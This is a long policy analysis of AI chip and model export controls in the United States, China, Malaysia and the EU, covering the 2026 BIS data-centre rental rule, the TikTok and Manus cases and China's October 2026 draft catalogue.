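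Ninety days looks too short. The operator has to have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, and Microsoft waited four months for its licence in the Emirates after the two governments had announced their agreement. The public comment period ends only 29 days before the deadline, so BIS has little time to correct a badly drawn definition before operators must act on it. If BIS receives hundreds of applications, it could extend the deadline, or it could let operators continue while it considers them. Otherwise some lawful businesses will have to cut off customers because of a queue in Washington. (BIS made separate provision for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect, which have 30 days to arrive if they meet certain conditions.)

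The threat of future restrictions is unusual. BIS would normally say that anyone who continued without a licence was violating the EAR. It may have chosen the weaker wording because an operator that keeps renting out chips it installed in 2024 is not exporting anything or changing what it does. BIS can refuse to let that operator have more chips in any case.

The rule's explanation also contains statements about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators have a good argument that they relied on BIS's own opinions, the first from 2009. As recently as June 2026, BIS said that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using their advanced chips if they otherwise complied with the EAR, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis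 & Rosenberg.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Operators do not need a licence under section 744.24 for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to Chinese internet companies with foreign users, since an online shop with customers in Jakarta benefits from having its computers nearby.

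It is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. A recommender system and a chatbot can run on the same chips, and a tenant can switch from one to the other in minutes without telling the operator. Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s and uses 1,500 for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot. If only the 500 chatbot chips count, they total 7.9 million TPP, and the operator needs no licence. If the tenant then moves 300 of the recommendation chips to training a language model, the total rises to 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence.

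The operator knows how many chips a customer rents and how much electricity the chips use, but may not know what they are calculating. It could ask the customer to certify the use, put the recommender chips on a separate network, or demand the right to inspect the software. Customers with trade secrets will resist inspection. The distinction between recommenders and language models may also become less clear, because a company can use a large language model to decide what to recommend. A customer could then truthfully say that it was training a language model for its online shop.

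### Why the rule does not need to treat rental as an export

The Commerce Department's June order on two Anthropic models was open to the objection that a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives no export. Section 744.24 avoids the equivalent objection about chips because the export it regulates is the shipment of the chips to the data centre. Whether that shipment needs a licence depends on what the data centre will do with the chips.

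BIS has long controlled exports in this way. For example, a company needs a licence to sell an ordinary pump to a buyer who will use it to make chemical weapons. BIS doesn't have to show that making the weapons is itself an export. The new rule adds another forbidden use.

The same reasoning applies to chips already abroad. When the Tokyo operator decides to rent its H100s to a company in Hangzhou, the chips stay in their racks, but the change of use counts as an in-country transfer.

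BIS could therefore leave its old opinions mostly intact. Wiley concludes that the rule, on its face, considerably narrows the position that providing computing power is not subject to the EAR, but does not entirely overturn it. The rule also depends on the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which brings chips made in Taiwan under US law wherever they go. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope when it repealed the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Without that scope, the owner of a Taiwanese-made chip in Norway might have been able to argue that US law did not apply.

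Because of this legal basis, the rule covers a rental only if the chips undergo an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad. Chips that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas undergo none of these, and BIS accordingly describes the rule as a control on overseas data centres. A Chinese company can apparently still rent 100,000 chips in Texas over the internet, unless some other restriction applies to that company or its purpose. It would be strange if the rule moved Chinese customers from Malaysian data centres to American ones, although American authorities could supervise the American centres more easily.

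### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would extend that authority to remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had apparently not passed it by early December.

If the bill became law, BIS could require a licence for the rental itself, including rentals of chips in Texas and rentals that began before any rule existed. It could also hold the cloud provider directly responsible for each customer, regardless of who exported the chips or what that exporter knew at the time.

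The bill could matter even more for models than for chips. A chip rule based on end use applies to a physical object, but a company that offers hosted access to a model sends only the model's answers abroad. An explicit power over remote access would give the government a much stronger legal basis for an order like the one on Fable 5, provided that the model or the chips it runs on were controlled items.

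The bill would still leave BIS to decide which customers, uses and amounts of computing power needed a licence, and the problems with shared pools and recommender systems would remain. A broad power would also worry customers of American cloud companies who have no connection with China but have seen how quickly BIS can act. Congress could limit the bill to particular countries or to large amounts of computing power, which would still give BIS the power it needs for cases like Alibaba's.

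### Licences for five countries

Under the second main requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

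Section 744.24 could not achieve this alone, because it depends on what the exporter knows. If a distributor in Singapore lies about where the chips are going, an honest exporter does not know the real destination and so needs no licence under that section. A licence requirement based on destination lets officials examine an application before the chips leave.

Companies that are based in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, do not need this licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. They still need one under section 744.24 if they rent enough of the chips to Chinese customers. For six imaginary shipments of 2,000 H100s, the results would be:

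| Buyer and location | Main customers | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company, Malaysia | Malaysian banks | No, if the exporter reports the shipment |
| American cloud company, Malaysia | A Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysian cloud company, Malaysia | Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysian cloud company, Japan | Japanese banks | No |
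| Japanese cloud company, Japan | A Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese cloud company, Japan | A Chinese online shop's recommender system | No |

The requirement may burden small buyers. A Thai university could have bought eight H100s through the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. BIS has repealed most of that rule's exceptions, so the university now seems to need a licence.

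This rule adds five countries, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted more than 120. Smugglers can avoid the narrower rule by moving. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur can close and reopen in Manila, where an exporter needs no licence unless it knows something is wrong. BIS can add the Philippines later, but it took 17 months to list Megaspeed after inspecting it, and a new shell company needs only a few months to place its orders.

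BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and will consider restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for chips, or downgrading their status under American export law. It may put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them.

Import restrictions would be an unusually severe penalty, because they could hurt exporters of furniture or palm oil who have nothing to do with AI chips. BIS does not define tolerance. Singapore, for example, helps with inspections but does not enforce American export rules, and Washington could call that cooperation or tolerance depending on relations at the time. The threat would be more useful if BIS stated what it expected governments to do, such as answering inspection requests within 30 days.

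The rule also affects chip designers in such countries. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in places where AI chips require a licence. This is meant to stop a Chinese company from designing its own AI chip through an office in a third country and having a foreign factory make it, which would otherwise be an obvious alternative to renting.

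### Effects on cloud providers

Cloud companies outside the United States now have to do much of what the US cloud proposal of January 2024 would have required of American ones. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

The duty to investigate is wider than the licence requirement. A Chinese shareholder with a 30 percent stake does not trigger the requirement for a start-up whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore. But the operator still has to find out about the shareholder and consider whether someone in China really runs the company. Chinese founders who move their company's headquarters to Singapore may escape the licence requirement, even if they keep their engineers in Beijing. An operator who accepts such a customer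 risks BIS treating the new headquarters as a fiction.

Ownership can also change during a contract. Suppose an operator in Seoul rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore start-up for three years, and in the second year a company in Shanghai buys the start-up. The ultimate parent is now Chinese, and the rental exceeds the threshold. The operator must get a licence or take back 243 chips, which bring in $5.3 million a year at $2.50 an hour each. A well-drafted contract would require the tenant to tell the operator about a takeover in advance and let the operator reduce the service without paying damages. It would also forbid the tenant to sublet to undisclosed customers. Contracts from before November 2026 may lack these terms, which could leave operators in breach of either the contract or the rule.

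Putting Chinese customers on separate chips makes compliance easier to prove, but it costs money. Cloud companies profit from pooling customers whose busy hours differ, and the separate chips will sometimes stand idle while other customers wait. Small operators will probably find it simpler to limit their Chinese tenants to a combined 757 H100s, or to refuse them.

American cloud companies gain an advantage in the five countries. If Microsoft and a Malaysian competitor both want to serve a bank in Kuala Lumpur, Microsoft can install new chips as soon as Nvidia delivers them, while the competitor waits for a licence. This difference is partly justified, because BIS can penalise an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But the exemption depends on nationality, so a Malaysian operator doesn't qualify even if it has excellent security and no Chinese customers. The AI Diffusion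 Rule at least let such a company become a validated end user.

### Reactions in Asia and Washington

Malaysia has the most to lose among the five. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its 117 data centres together have a maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts each. A Chinese tenant would exceed the new threshold with chips that use just over 0.5% of an average site's maximum demand.

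In the Malaysian government's first response, on November 18, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should follow the American restrictions. He also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 projects once American officials had formally communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

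Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating two weeks later. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The condition he described would let American companies export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States. Section 744.24 concerns chips that arrive in data centres, so he may have been talking about a separate negotiation. The rule binds exporters and operators directly, so it does not depend on Malaysia's agreement, but Anwar's government can make it much easier or harder to enforce.

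It is too early to measure the effect on investment. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres, who said investors had become more selective but had not left. He expected projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers to struggle to raise funds. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously from Shanghai, thought up to half of the future capacity that companies had signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. He said some operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of the capacity for Chinese clients.

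That estimate comes from one person and is at the high end of what seems plausible, because other customers would probably take some of the space. Mustaffa's other industry sources expected less damage to data centres with a broad range of clients, and noted that Malaysia also hosts social media and online shopping, some of which the recommender exemption should protect. In *Sekatan cip AS tidak jejaskan komitmen pelabur ke Malaysia*, Hashim (2026) reported on December 6 that the curbs had not weakened investors' commitment to the country. But investors rarely announce within three weeks that they are leaving, so their spending in 2027 will be a better test.

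Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the country was working with the United States to enforce the chip rules while the investigation of Megaspeed continued.

Chinese companies could get around Beijing's own limits on importing American chips by renting them abroad, and the rule makes this harder. They can now apply for a licence through their provider, rent in small quantities, look for computing capacity in the United States, or buy what Chinese chips they can get, as Beijing has been encouraging them to do.

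Supporters of stricter controls in Washington welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called it "an important step" and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But the rule still lets officials approve any rental, and the same administration had approved large chip sales to China earlier in the year. Section 744.24 could end large-scale renting or only put it on record, depending on how many applications BIS grants out of those due by February.

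### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it. It ended the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and removed several of the related exceptions and the entry for model weights, 4E091. Exporters to countries such as Poland now need a licence only if they know that the data centre will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The rule restored the older requirements for China, Russia and parts of the Middle East and Central Asia to their earlier form.

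BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. It also kept the exception for developing, manufacturing and storing chips, which matters to Nvidia's suppliers and engineers abroad.

The repeal ended a period in which, Morrison Foerster notes, exporters could not be sure which parts of the unenforced rule were still valid, because some parts had restated earlier guidance. It also means that no entry on the Control List now covers model weights by name. A company that wants to sell closed weights to a customer in India no longer faces even an unenforced licence requirement, though BIS could still require a licence by letter.

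## Export licensing by China, Malaysia and the European Union

In October 2026, a month before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed its export-control entry for model weights, China proposed export controls on large models, AI agents and computing clusters. Chinese officials already had a say over the sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, and earlier in the year they had made Meta give up an AI company it had bought. Malaysia and the European Union control much less, but a company moving AI chips may need their permission as well as the US government's.

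### China's catalogue of technologies

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology publish a catalogue of technologies that firms may not export at all, or may export only with a licence. The catalogue dates from 2001, and the ministries revised it in 2008, 2020 and 2023, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). They revised it again in July 2025, adding methods for making battery cathodes and for extracting lithium and gallium. They also dropped the controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

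An exporter of restricted technology in China must apply twice. It first asks its province's commerce authorities for a letter of intent, which they and the science authorities decide on within 30 working days. The exporter may begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer only after it receives the letter. After signing the contract, it submits the contract and waits up to 15 more working days for the licence, without which the contract has no effect. The two reviews can take nine weeks in total, not counting the negotiations. An American exporter can negotiate before applying, so it knows the terms of the deal when it applies.

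### TikTok's algorithm

On August 28, 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis to the restricted list. The next day the official news agency Xinhua quoted a trade professor who advised ByteDance to consider suspending the sale talks. ByteDance said it would comply with the rule. It could still sell the app's brand and user accounts, but it needed the Chinese government's permission to sell the system that chooses each user's videos, which many considered the app's most valuable part.

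That sale never happened. In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and forbade ByteDance to cooperate with the new owner in running the algorithm. American law then required a full separation that a Chinese rule let Beijing prevent. One group of American investors offered to buy the business without the algorithm.

The two governments settled the matter by negotiation. In September 2025 a Chinese official said the two sides had agreed on licensing the algorithm. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American operations, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent. The venture was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data under a licence from ByteDance. It is doubtful that such a licence counts as ending cooperation with ByteDance, as the law requires, but President Trump had declared that the deal satisfied the law.

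The catalogue entry therefore gave Beijing an effective veto over a sale in another country. The entry's own effect is hard to judge because China was also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths at the time.

### Manus and the move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company for $2 billion that December.

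On January 8, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would assess Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert. Manus executives reportedly faced restrictions on leaving China during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the commission's statement was one line long and did not name Meta.

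The commission blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus under China's 2021 rules on the security review of foreign investment, not under the technology catalogue. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* says Beijing had never publicly used this tool before. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under those rules.

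Investment review suited the case better than the export catalogue. To use the catalogue, officials would have had to identify a listed technology that had left China, and the catalogue had no entry for AI agents. Manus also relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Under the investment rules, officials needed only to find a threat to national security, and they could order the parties to reverse a completed deal. Chinese law makes such decisions final, so the companies could not appeal to a court.

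The order's weak point was jurisdiction. According to an analysis published by Chambers, the whole transaction on its face took place outside China, since an American company was buying a Singaporean one. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" and not to a legal entity, apparently to look past the corporate structure. It concludes that moving abroad does not protect a company whose founders, core technology or research base came from China or are still connected with it. Peng, Shen and Sun (2026), in *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition*, say the deal had compliance issues with the review process, which may mean that the parties should have filed for review before closing. The commission gave no reasons, so other start-ups that move to Singapore cannot tell which connections to China matter.

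Meta complied anyway. It had reason to, since it earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, nine times what it paid for Manus. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the acquisition, and gave them until August 23 to make copies. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that Manus planned to operate independently again. The founders were back in control by September, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described the ownership as unsettled and mentioned talks for Tencent to become the largest shareholder.

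Companies can return shares and delete data, but no order can undo whatever Meta's engineers learned about how Manus worked in the four months before the order.

### The October 2026 draft

On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) divided the AI technologies into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until November 15, and by early December the ministries had apparently not published a final version.

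The draft would forbid the export of AI that generates malicious code and varies it to avoid detection. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also forbid exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Exporting AI that helps people find software flaws would require a licence. The banned and licensed categories may be hard to separate, because a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws may also be good at writing code to exploit them, as the American government feared with Fable 5.

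Among ordinary models, China's proposed controls would target the top-ranked ones, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A threshold based on rank would not become outdated as a threshold of 10^26 operations would. However, a competitor's release could change whether a developer needs a licence, even if the developer's own model stayed the same.

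A ministry spokesperson explained in answers published by Phoenix (2026) that the test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. Hosted access is therefore not an export, even to a restricted model, but installing the model on servers abroad is. Some exports that need a licence would get one automatically, almost as soon as the firm files. The results differ from the American rules in several ways:

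| How the model reaches foreign users | Chinese draft, for a restricted model | American rules, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | Not an export | Probably not an export, but BIS required a licence for two models in June |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered | No licence for most countries |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic | No licence for most countries |
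| Customer's servers abroad | Licence | No licence for most countries |
| Publication of the weights | Automatic licence | No licence |

The Chinese draft most closely resembles the American rule of January 2025, which also controlled the transfer of weights but not hosted access. Like that rule, it would do little to prevent distillation. The Chinese government may accept this because many Chinese developers earn money abroad by selling hosted access.

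While the draft is pending, firms must register before they export any of the listed technologies. Exporting includes transferring ownership to someone abroad, licensing the technology for use there, and a foreign entity becoming the owner or actual controller of technology in China. A purchase like Meta's would therefore require registration if the technology were still in China. Firms must state the recipient, the country, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. The requirement took effect on October 16 and covers exports that had begun but were not complete that day. Like the reporting rules that BIS proposed in 2024, it gives officials information before they decide what to license.

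### Open weights

Since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Webster recounts, people have speculated that Beijing would eventually force Chinese AI to become more closed, but open releases have continued. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) thought Beijing was edging towards such limits, which would have mirrored Washington's. The October draft was milder, and the ministry said that most AI technologies could still be exported freely, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

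The controls would not cover models that are already public. A developer would need an automatic licence before publishing a new model in a restricted category. Although this may well be a formality, officials would learn of each important release in advance and could stop one by withdrawing the automatic treatment, without writing a new rule.

On October 22, six days after registration began, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that the account also said AI companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the approval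 did not open a new market. The quick approval is weak evidence of how officials will treat a less famous company, because they had an obvious interest in using these two to reassure foreign customers.

### Travel by AI staff

China can also restrict travel by people who know how a model was made. It has reportedly done so with Manus's executives, and the press reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports. The October draft contains no general travel rule for AI staff, and China does not seem to have published one elsewhere.

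Informal restrictions can stop China from losing know-how that a licence for training methods could hardly control. But they place a heavy burden on individuals, who have no published rule to consult and may be unable to appeal. They could also make Chinese researchers abroad less willing to return.

### Malaysia's permit for American chips

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country needed a permit. The requirement also covers transshipment and transit, in which chips only pass through Malaysia. Press reports earlier that month had said the US government was considering limits on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, which probably explains the timing.

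The legal basis is section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Someone who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them. The ministry said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

The scope of the rule is therefore uncertain. The announcement seems to require a permit for every shipment, but section 12 depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. A Penang trader who honestly believes that 100 H100s are going to a bank in Vietnam seems to need a permit under the announcement but not under section 12. Adding the chips to the list would settle the question. The announcement also gave no performance threshold, and it is unclear whether a chip designed in California but made in Taiwan is "of US origin".

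No permit, refusal or prosecution under the rule seems to be public. In November 2026 the government was investigating alleged re-exports of chips, which might lead to the first case. The permit requirement would not have affected Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba, because chips that stay in Johor are not exported. The requirement also did not keep Malaysia off the list of five countries in the American rule of November 2026.

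### The European Union's dual-use regulation

Regulation 2021/821 governs EU export controls and applies directly in all 27 member states. It contains a common list of controlled goods, software and technology, which the European Commission updates. National authorities decide on licences, however, so a company in Lyon applies to the French government. If one country has refused an export, another must consult it before approving essentially the same transaction, but may still approve it.

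The regulation explicitly defines exporting to include sending software or technology outside the EU electronically, or making it available in electronic form to people outside. A company may therefore have exported a controlled file once it puts the file on a server in Frankfurt and gives a customer in Brazil the means to download it, even if the customer never does. BIS, by contrast, has said that potential access alone is not a release. It is less clear whether a company makes software available to a user in Brazil by only letting them run it on the Frankfurt server, and national authorities could disagree on this.

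Under these provisions, storing a controlled file on a server in Virginia is an export, but storing it in another EU country is not. Unlike the American rules, the regulation has no exemption for data under strong end-to-end encryption. A general authorisation lets companies send most listed items to the United States, Britain, Japan and a few other partners without an individual licence. Another general authorisation covers some transfers of software and technology within a corporate group.

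No entry on the list appears to name model weights, and even if one did, the public-domain exclusion would leave open-weight models outside the technology controls. A Paris developer can normally send closed weights to a customer in India without a licence, unless one of the regulation's catch-all provisions applies. These cover uses such as weapons of mass destruction, and military use in a country under an arms embargo. An authority can inform an exporter that a particular shipment needs a licence under these provisions, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter. But French officials could not easily use that power to block a chatbot for all users outside the EU.

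The EU's control list covers some computing hardware. An older entry controls powerful computers based on their speed at 64-bit operations, which AI developers rarely need. Nvidia's B300 is much faster than the older H100 for AI but scores lower under this entry because it is much slower at 64-bit operations. In September 2025 the Commission added advanced computing integrated circuits and assemblies to the list. It gave the example of programmable logic devices rather than the main processors in AI data centres, so exporters have to check each product against the technical text.

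A member state can also adopt its own controls for reasons of public security. The Netherlands did this in 2023 for some machines that make advanced chips. France could do the same for model weights, and other members could then apply the French list to exports from their own territory. Until they did, a developer might be able to export from a different member state, since goods and software generally move freely within the EU. The EU has complained that American quotas divided its single market, and national lists for AI would also divide it, though less severely.

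### When two systems meet

The four systems differ in reach and openness as well as in what they control:

| | Main AI controls | Reach outside the territory | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced chips and their use by overseas data centres; models by individual letter | Follows foreign-made chips worldwide | Detailed rules, but few licences or letters |
| China | Recommendation algorithms; leading models and agents in the draft | Mostly technology leaving China, but investment review reached a Singapore company | Catalogue and drafts, but little about decisions |
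| Malaysia | American AI chips leaving the country | None | A short announcement and the underlying statute |
| European Union | Some computers and advanced chips | Little, apart from licence conditions | Regulation, list and aggregate licensing figures |

China has tried to copy the American practice of controlling exports from other countries. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The usual American threshold is 25 percent. China said it would review applications for some chip and military AI uses individually. It suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with Washington.

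A company that faces two licence requirements can usually comply by obtaining both licences. If a Malaysian operator wants to move 500 H100s from Johor to Jakarta, it needs an American licence for Indonesia and presumably a Malaysian permit. Either government can stop the move even if the other allows it. The operator's main problem is timing, since one permission may expire before the other arrives.

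The October draft would give a chip designer in Shanghai an automatic licence to send a design to a foreign factory, because Beijing wants Chinese firms to have access to those factories. The designer could get the design out of China almost immediately but be unable to get the finished chips back, because the United States presumes that advanced chips are controlled AI chips.

The worst conflicts arise when one government demands a transfer that another can forbid, as with TikTok, or when two governments set incompatible conditions, as with the H200s in Hong Kong. More detailed applications would not have helped in either case, because the companies could not satisfy both governments until the governments changed their terms.
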